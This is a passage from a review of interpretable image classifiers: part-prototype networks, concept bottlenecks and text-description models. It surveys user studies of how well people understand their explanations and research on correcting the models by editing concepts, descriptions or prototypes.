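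The workers also saw simplified explanations, which left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights. When choosing among four species, they made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. The full explanations might have helped more, or they might have overwhelmed people, as ProtoTree's did in pilot studies.

Despite these results, the workers wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing how many answers they got right. Liking an explanation and feeling that one understands it are therefore poor evidence that it helps people catch errors.

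### Good guesses from poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. They consider its fine-grained rating scales unreliable, and they point out that ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes can include parts of the bird that had little to do with the match. They also object that HIVE hid the similarity scores, which the model itself uses.

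In their own study, they outlined the matching area more closely and tested six part-prototype models, including three further variants of ProtoPNet. The images showed birds, cars, and cats, dogs and their relatives. In three tasks, online workers judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject, whether the prototype and the matching region in a new image showed the same thing, and which class the model had predicted.

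| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. A prototype can clearly show a beak even if the network matches it to something else. The low acceptance rate for matches is better evidence than HIVE's correlations that prototype models' measure of similarity differs from people's.

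Yet the same workers guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96% of the time. The display showed a class number and a confidence level next to each of the ten strongest prototypes, and workers were told to look at the class numbers. They could therefore find the answer by checking which number appeared most often with high confidence, without comparing any pictures. Their success shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but they may not have understood what was being added.

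ProtoPool did much worse, probably because its prototypes serve several classes and each came with three class numbers instead of one. Even 48.8% is generous, because Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. On birds, this was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions. Sharing prototypes means fewer are needed, but here it made individual decisions harder to follow.

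People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) cites a study in which 15 participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's "totally useful" for identifying the class. The workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted far more prototypes and preferred ProtoTree's, but they had to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying that the picture showed a bird because of that part. A clear picture of a beak is a good reason to call something a bird, even if it doesn't help identify the species.

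### Several patches for each prototype

If one patch leaves people guessing whether the match concerns colour, shape or texture, several patches might settle the question. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, changed prototype models so that they could show more than one. In ProtoPNet, a prototype is a single point in the embedding space. In their version, called ProtoConcepts, it is a ball with centre c and radius r, and the similarity of an image patch z is

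min( log((‖z − c‖² + 1) / (‖z − c‖² + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) )

ProtoConcepts represents each prototype as a ball in the network's feature space and gives every image patch inside the ball the same similarity score. The model can then show all the training patches inside the ball as examples of the prototype, and the user can look for what they share. Training penalises large radii, because a large ball might collect patches that have little in common. Accuracy on CUB hardly changed. With the VGG-19 network, it was 77.9% for ProtoConcepts and 78.0% for ProtoPNet.

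For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch included the red throat, which field guides use to tell males from females. The patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader feature, covering the grey head and the transition to the body. A user who saw only one of them could easily have settled on "red throat". (The two models learned their prototypes separately, so this doesn't prove that ProtoPNet's prototype had the broader meaning too.)

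To test whether the extra patches help, Ma, Zhao and colleagues showed online workers explanations for the two species that a model considered most likely and asked which one it had predicted. For each model, about 50 people answered questions about ten photographs. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically significant. The researchers didn't ask participants what the patches had in common, so the result is only indirect evidence that they understood the concept better.

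How understandable ProtoPNet appears depends at least as much on the task and display as on the model. It scored 51.5% in this study and 96.0% in Davoodi and colleagues'. Workers in this study had to separate the model's two closest candidates without seeing any class probabilities, while Davoodi and colleagues showed theirs confidence levels and kept only images that ten prototypes could explain.

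### How many attributes people can handle

A labelled attribute makes clear what the user should look for, but the user still has to find it in the picture, and a long list makes this harder. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 online workers and photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Each worker saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked those that were present. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes, and the class with the highest score counted as the worker's prediction of what the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

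| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's class predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The researchers chose only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Concepts gave people little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. Longer lists made people worse at recognising concepts but not at predicting the model's answer, perhaps because a single mistake matters less among 32 concepts than among 8.

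Workers also chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts after seeing how many of the model's predictions each could account for. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based on stated preferences, and recognition had already become worse with far fewer concepts. LaBo and the usual bottleneck for CUB both use far more than 32.

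A short list of familiar words can still mislead people if the concept labels came from the wrong images. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same trained scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. When the team used each collection to name 123 of the network's internal units, 60 received very different names, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. Concept activation vectors learned from the two collections for the same word had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although most could detect the concept reasonably well in their own collection. A person who reads "road" in an explanation understands the word but can't tell how much it reflects the classifier and how much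 it reflects Pascal.

The team raises a further doubt because it found CUB's attributes much harder to learn than its species. The median scores were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species, on a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each label is. If a network recognises the species more easily than the beak shape, it probably doesn't use the beak shape to identify the species. The comparison seems to exaggerate the difference, since the attribute scores come from simple classifiers on a general-purpose network and the species scores come from the model being explained. Koh and colleagues showed that a bottleneck trained on the attributes detects them far better.

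### Ratings of text descriptions

The evidence on text descriptions consists mostly of ratings. The most informative come from Yang and colleagues, who had online workers check LaBo's phrases against photographs. Three workers rated each of 100 phrases per dataset. The study also included a version of LaBo that picks its phrases at random from the same candidates. In the table, factuality is the share of a class's photographs that a phrase describes, and groundability is the same share among the ten photographs CLIP ranked highest for the phrase.

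| | LaBo | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown vocabulary | 10.2% | 10.5% |

People could read most of the phrases but had much more trouble finding in the photographs what the phrases described. LaBo's selection procedure made this worse for the images CLIP ranked highest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the procedure favours specific, varied phrases, which CLIP matches to the right images less reliably. The procedure's small gain in accuracy with full training data does not seem to justify the loss in groundability. On ImageNet, however, LaBo's phrases did better on both measures than phrases taken from Wikipedia or the dictionary-like database WordNet.

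A phrase can have low factuality because it is false or because it describes something a photograph can't show, such as where a bird breeds. Neither kind of phrase helps people check a prediction against the picture.

Participants in the user study for *Show and Tell* rated how far a set of images shared a common concept, which again tests the concept rather than the prediction. The questionnaire in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also covers the prediction. Volunteers see an image, the model's prediction and a few phrases, such as "stunning bird that is full of color" for a lorikeet. They rate from 1 to 5 whether the phrases are visually identifiable, whether they describe the image faithfully, and whether there is "a clear causal relationship" between explanation and prediction. Volunteers can judge the first two by looking at the image, but they can't observe what caused the prediction,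 so the third rating can only measure how plausible the phrases sound as reasons. A bottleneck could score well on all three even if it would classify just as accurately with random words.

A better test would hide the prediction and ask people to work it out from the phrases and their scores, as Davoodi and colleagues did for prototypes. Published tests of this kind for text descriptions seem to be very rare, if any exist.

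### Comparisons between kinds of concept

In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants, who ranged from beginners to ornithologists, saw four types of explanation for the app's answers: heat maps, example images, named concepts and prototypes. They preferred concepts and prototypes, which they found closer to how people explain things. They said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, to learn about birds, and to take photographs that the app could identify more easily.

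The team had no access to Merlin's model, so it drew the explanations itself. Such mock-ups show what people would like to receive, but they lack the errors and odd similarity judgements of a real network. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* nevertheless cites the interviews as evidence that explanations "indeed help humans determine when to trust the AI systems". The Merlin users had only said they intended to use explanations this way. When participants in HIVE had to use explanations to decide whether to trust predictions, they accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

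The preference for both concepts and prototypes led Wan and colleagues to combine them. Their model, SPANet, uses a version of CLIP to attach text tags such as "black eye" to image parts, so it can both show a part and name it. Users then don't have to guess what a part represents, but the tag is only as reliable as CLIP's labelling of that part.

Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes for CUB photographs, again as mock-ups. They compared ways of presenting an explanation and didn't try to find out which kind works best. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones. One let users hide less important items with a slider, another showed more information when they hovered over the image or a concept, and the third let them edit the bird,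 such as its wing colour, and see how the explanation changed.

Participants preferred the mouse-over version to the static one, and found it the easiest of all the versions for connecting the explanation to the picture. It worked by adding what each kind of explanation lacks. Pointing at a prototype or heat map showed the name of the nearest body part, and pointing at a named concept showed a dot at its place on the bird. Editing the bird overwhelmed half of the participants but helped six of them correct a misunderstanding. Sixteen of the 24 had found the static list of concepts confusing, some because they didn't know why certain entries were crossed out. The entries were labels for ordinary bird parts, so the confusion came from the display rather than the vocabulary.

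Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant difference between the four versions in how well people felt they understood the model. They did not use a real model, so there were no real predictions to check. Neither their study nor the one by Kim, Watkins and colleagues included text descriptions of a class, so the claim that people understand text descriptions better than image parts still lacks a direct test.

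## How people correct a model through its concepts

Suppose a birdwatcher notices that a model has missed the red shoulder patch in a photograph of a red-winged blackbird. If the model uses labelled attributes, she can set the score for "red shoulder patch" to 1, and the model's final step then predicts the species again. Researchers call this an intervention, and it normally affects only that photograph. In a text-based model, she can rewrite the phrase about the shoulder, which changes how the model scores red-winged blackbirds in every photograph. In a prototype model, she can remove or replace a misleading image part.

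### Correcting attribute scores

Koh and colleagues tested interventions without human participants. A program replaced the model's attribute scores with the dataset's labels, simulating a person who never makes mistakes. For knee x-rays, it corrected the ten features in a fixed order that the team had worked out on separate images. Correcting two features lowered the error from more than 0.4 grade points to about 0.3. Because most of the labels came from a single radiologist, the team sees a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but says only careful studies with people could establish this.

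How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. With all ten features corrected, the independent bottleneck had a lower error than the sequential and joint ones, because its final step was trained on true feature labels, which a correction supplies. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. One joint model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, became slightly less accurate when true values replaced its concept scores.

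When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network in the final step with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. This is inconvenient because a linear layer is much easier for a person to read.

For birds, the program corrected attributes in groups, since knowing a wing's colour gives the value of every wing-colour attribute. It picked the groups in random order and skipped body parts that were hidden in the photograph. The independent bottleneck became substantially more accurate, but only after several groups had been corrected. The standard joint model did not improve. One likely reason is that its final step uses logits, and no particular logit value means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections,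 but it was less accurate without them.

The bird results are optimistic, as the team acknowledges, because the program never misjudges an attribute and takes its corrections from the species-level labels. A birdwatcher reporting what she saw would sometimes contradict those labels, so her corrections would probably help less than the program's.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues, in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), argue that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to respond well to corrections. Their training procedure simulates them. It replaces some concept scores with true labels, makes T further corrections, and minimises

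(error before + γᵀ × error after) / (1 + γᵀ)

where both errors concern the class and γ is usually 1.1. After six corrections, a wrong class therefore counts about 1.8 times as much as it did before them. Another part of the model learns which concept to ask about next. It imitates a program that knows the true class and chooses the concept whose correction would raise that class's probability most. With corrections, the resulting model clearly outperformed earlier ones, and it remained competitive without them.

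### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Correcting a model's concepts can raise its overall accuracy and still cause many new mistakes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on CUB that moderately raised the scores of concepts labelled as present in each photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The changes corrected 60.67% of the wrong predictions (roughly 830 photographs) but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong (roughly 440).

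One way this can happen is that two errors cancel out. Suppose a dark photograph shows a bird of species A, which has neither black wings nor a black crown, but the model marks both as present. The numbers here are invented, and the final step uses

score of A − score of B = 1 + 2 × (black wings) − 2 × (black crown)

| Scores used | Black wings | Black crown | A − B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
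| The model's own | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Wings corrected | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |
| Both corrected | 0 | 0 | 1 | A |

Someone who corrects only the wings gets the wrong species, although the correction is true.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this problem across whole datasets. For a set S of concepts, they define

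harm(S) = average class error after correcting S − average class error before

Harm is called partial harm if S contains only some of the concepts, and endpoint harm if S contains all of them. Partial harm is more relevant in practice because few people would check dozens of attributes for one photograph.

The models in this paper have unnamed units alongside the named scores, a kind of leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had previously defended as potentially benign. Correcting a named score leaves the unnamed units unchanged. Suppose glare often hides the black wings of one species, and an unnamed unit responds to that species. The final step can learn that this unit together with "no black wings" indicates the species. Correcting the score to "black wings" while the unit is still active then produces a combination that was rare in training.

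Verghese and colleagues prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, one on the unnamed units and one on the named scores, don't guarantee safe corrections. For any probability p below ½ that a concept score is wrong, and any positive number n, they construct a case in which the named scores meet their condition exactly and the unnamed units fall short of the class information they should supply by only

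h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Correcting the concept still raises the average squared error by at least np. If p is 0.01, the shortfall h(p) is only about 0.06, but n can be arbitrarily large. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real models have this problem.

To find out, the team drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes from CUB and trained three models on each. The first had no special training for corrections. The second also minimised the class error with all concepts corrected, which is Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier remedy. The third had a further penalty,

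average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

which is zero if no additional correction raises the error. The penalty adjusts the unnamed units and the final step but can't directly change the named scores. The team then corrected the attributes in 512 random orders.

| Training | Harm with all concepts corrected | Largest harm along the way, average | Orders with a harmful point | Accuracy without corrections |
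|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% |
| Earlier remedy | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| Earlier remedy and penalty | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The earlier remedy made it safe to correct everything, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the average error still rose above its starting level at some point. This figure overstates the problem because it counts any rise, however small, at any stage of a long series of corrections. The largest rises were small on average, and the penalty reduced them by 92.6%. A person would also choose which attributes to correct rather than proceed at random.

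Harm tended to be greater when the chosen attributes left out more information about the species. An incomplete vocabulary is the main argument for allowing leakage, but it therefore also makes corrections riskier. Verghese and colleagues count leakage as harmless if correcting another concept never raises the average error, whichever concepts someone has already corrected. Their penalty brings models closer to this condition, but the average error still rose at some point in about half of the correction orders. Even a model that met the condition could misclassify individual photographs after a true correction, because the definition uses averages.

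### What people do when they can intervene

Programs that simulate interventions correct every error they are supposed to, but people don't. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could change the model's concept values. The odds that they changed at least one were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly as when it had detected them correctly, so participants noticed some of the errors. But the fitted regression implies that a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of the trials with wrong concepts, or about 35% when participants who didn't interact are excluded.

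People also adjust concepts to explore a model's behaviour. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts' interventions were split almost evenly between exploring and correcting errors, while lay participants with accurate models mostly explored. Exploring is sensible because someone who removes "red shoulder patch" and sees the prediction change learns that the concept's score affects the prediction.

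Both groups intervened less over time. The researchers suggest that participants had come to understand the model, but concede the novelty may also have worn off. Lay participants still intervened more often when concepts were wrong, so boredom probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Making a model more responsive to users' corrections also makes their mistakes more harmful. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that, on CUB, models in which less information bypassed the concepts gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. Concept embedding models, which give the final step a whole vector for each concept, gained less from right corrections than ordinary bottlenecks.

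Users may also have to make the same correction many times, because each intervention applies to only one image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a memory that stores past corrections and applies them to new images with similar errors, though it could also apply a mistaken correction to those images.

### Rewriting the description of a class

Text edits apply to a whole class from the start. Pham and colleagues show this with a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species not among CUB's 200. Their model, PEEB, describes each class with one phrase for each of 12 body parts. It classified the bird as an Indigo Bunting, which is also blue. The team copied the bunting's 12 phrases to create a 201st class, then rewrote the phrases for the throat and wings using a description from the website All About Birds. PEEB then classified the photograph correctly, and the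 match score between the wings and their phrase rose from 0.57 to 0.74.

PEEB adds up 12 matches for each class, and ten of the phrases are identical in the two classes, so those ten cancel out:

score of Eastern Bluebird − score of Indigo Bunting = change in throat match + (0.74 − 0.57)

The Indigo Bunting had the highest score among the original 200 classes, so the new class scores highest overall as long as the throat match doesn't fall by 0.17 or more. PEEB gave the new class a probability of only 4.45%, but that is about nine times an equal share among 201 classes.

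An advantage of text is that Pham and colleagues could add a species without training photographs or retraining, and anyone can trace the new answer to two phrases. But one photograph can't show how many other bluebirds the model would now recognize, or how many Indigo Buntings it would mistake for bluebirds. It also can't show that the phrases worked because of their meaning, since any words with a higher match would have had the same effect. The edited description won even though its breast phrase was still the bunting's, which is wrong for a bird the website describes as rusty or brick-red on the throat and breast. A proper test would use many photographs of both species and compare sensible edits with meaningless ones.

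Pham and colleagues had less success when they tried to correct descriptions on a larger scale. They collected expert descriptions of 183 CUB species and had GPT-4 revise PEEB's phrases accordingly. Simply replacing the old phrases didn't improve accuracy, because PEEB had learned unusual meanings for some of them, such as "creamy white" for bellies of other colours. The team then looked for descriptors to which PEEB responded correctly and revised the descriptions of only 17 species. Accuracy on these species rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 64.33% to 65.14%. These gains show what editing can achieve when the meanings the model has learned match the editor's. Correcting an arbitrary species would probably bring a result closer to that of the first attempt, which didn't improve accuracy.

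Menon and Vondrick edited descriptors to reduce a cultural bias. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and both CLIP and their method recognised Western weddings better than others. They wrote versions for West African, Chinese, Japanese and North Indian weddings, replacing "tuxedo" with "dashiki" in the West African one, for example. The model classified a photograph as a wedding if the original description or any of the four new ones scored higher than every other class.

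On ten photographs from each of the four traditions, CLIP was much more accurate with the edited class than with the class name alone. This shows how a person can find a narrow assumption in a model's text and change it. However, the edited class had five chances to match each photograph instead of one, and every description still contained the word "wedding". Some of the improvement could have come from the extra chances rather than from the clothing. Menon and Vondrick don't report a control with five irrelevant descriptions, which would have separated these effects. They also removed ImageNet's "bridegroom" class because it overlapped with weddings.

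People can also edit the text for a single photograph if the model classifies from a caption. Cagliyan and colleagues took test images from the 20 classes that their model misclassified most often and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. On flowers, it rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. This confirms that the classifier responds to the caption. But the added phrase was the top-ranked concept for the image's true class, so a user who didn't know the flower couldn't have chosen it that way. The procedure also didn't require the feature to be visible in the photograph.

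### Removing an image part

In a prototype model, a person might notice that a prototype for a seabird shows open water. Setting that prototype's weights to zero removes it from the class scores, but accuracy may fall because the other weights were trained with it in place.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) offers a way to adjust them immediately. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. The method approximates all the good settings of the final layer's weights as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of possible weights. Removing prototype j means requiring

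wⱼ = 0

which defines a flat slice through that space. If the slice cuts the ellipsoid, every point in the overlap is a good model without the prototype. If it misses, the program can warn the user that the prototype can't be removed without leaving the set of good models. The overlap is itself an ellipsoid, so the user can go on to remove another prototype in the same way.

The warning is useful because it shows when a model depends on something the user considers irrelevant. But the user can only remove a prototype as a whole. If it responds to both the colour and the shape of a wing, she can't drop the colour and keep the shape. She also has to recognise that a prototype is misleading, which isn't always clear from its patch.

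### Image parts with attribute names

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine image parts with labelled attributes. Their model predicts a class in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face, and masks everything else.
2. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and gives each prototype a probability.
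3. Each prototype has a list of attributes. The model averages these lists according to the prototypes' probabilities and rounds the result to hard labels.
4. A final network predicts the class from the hard labels.

If zᵢ is the embedding of image part i and eⱼ that of prototype j, the second and third steps are

qᵢⱼ = exp(sim(zᵢ, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, eₖ))

probability of attribute l = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ πⱼₗ

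where πⱼₗ is the probability of attribute l for prototype j. If a part matches one prototype almost perfectly, it simply takes over that prototype's attributes.

The model's prototypes form a table that a person can inspect without looking at any particular prediction. Each row pairs a picture with a list of attributes. For faces, one row pairs a piece of hair with "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". Halfway through training, the procedure replaces every learned picture with the closest part of a training image to keep the pictures realistic. The table also defines each attribute by its examples, so "red" might mean "looks like picture 1 or looks like picture 2". An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such list, so users have to trust that its "red" score responds to red things.

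People can edit the table by changing the attributes in a row, deleting a row, or adding a new picture, for which the model then predicts the attributes. These edits affect all images. For a single image, a person can also correct an attribute or change which prototype the model matched to a part.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the first two kinds of edit on pairs of coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, they labelled 30% of the 3s as 1 and 30% of the 4s as 8, so some prototypes had a picture of one digit and the label of another. Deleting the wrong rows raised accuracy on correctly labelled digits from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A few edits to the table repaired much of the damage without new training data. These errors were easy for an editor to find, though, because anyone can see that a 3 isn't a 1.

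Without edits, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck on digits. On celebrity faces, it was somewhat less accurate, at 78.5% against 81.3% for attributes and 83.0% against 84.0% for the final task. Corrections can also spread through the prototypes. If a person rejects one attribute, the model can exclude every prototype that has it, which may change other attributes too. In tests, this worked better than ordinary corrections on digits but worse on faces, where the attributes depend less on one another.

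Combining the two methods solves some problems of each. The image parts have names, so users don't have to guess what a match means. If the segmentation is right, the score for a belly attribute can't depend on the bird's head, because the model masks the rest of the image. The final network receives hard labels, so it can't use the difference between scores of 0.10 and 0.20.

It also has some of their weaknesses. The model needs attribute labels and a way to cut images into parts. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could supply the labels, but these models make mistakes of their own. If someone trained it on CUB's usual species-level labels, a brown wing could still end up in a row marked "black wings", though a user might see the mismatch. The table also can't show which features the network uses to match images. A row with a red wing and the label "red" may appear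 correct while the network matches new images to it by texture or compression artifacts, as happened with ProtoPNet.

A larger table makes the model more accurate but takes longer to check. The version for faces has 120 prototypes. Colamonaco and colleagues tested the model on digits, faces and computer-generated shapes, but not on birds, and they did not test it with users. It is therefore unknown whether people could find the wrong rows in a table of sparrow-wing prototypes.
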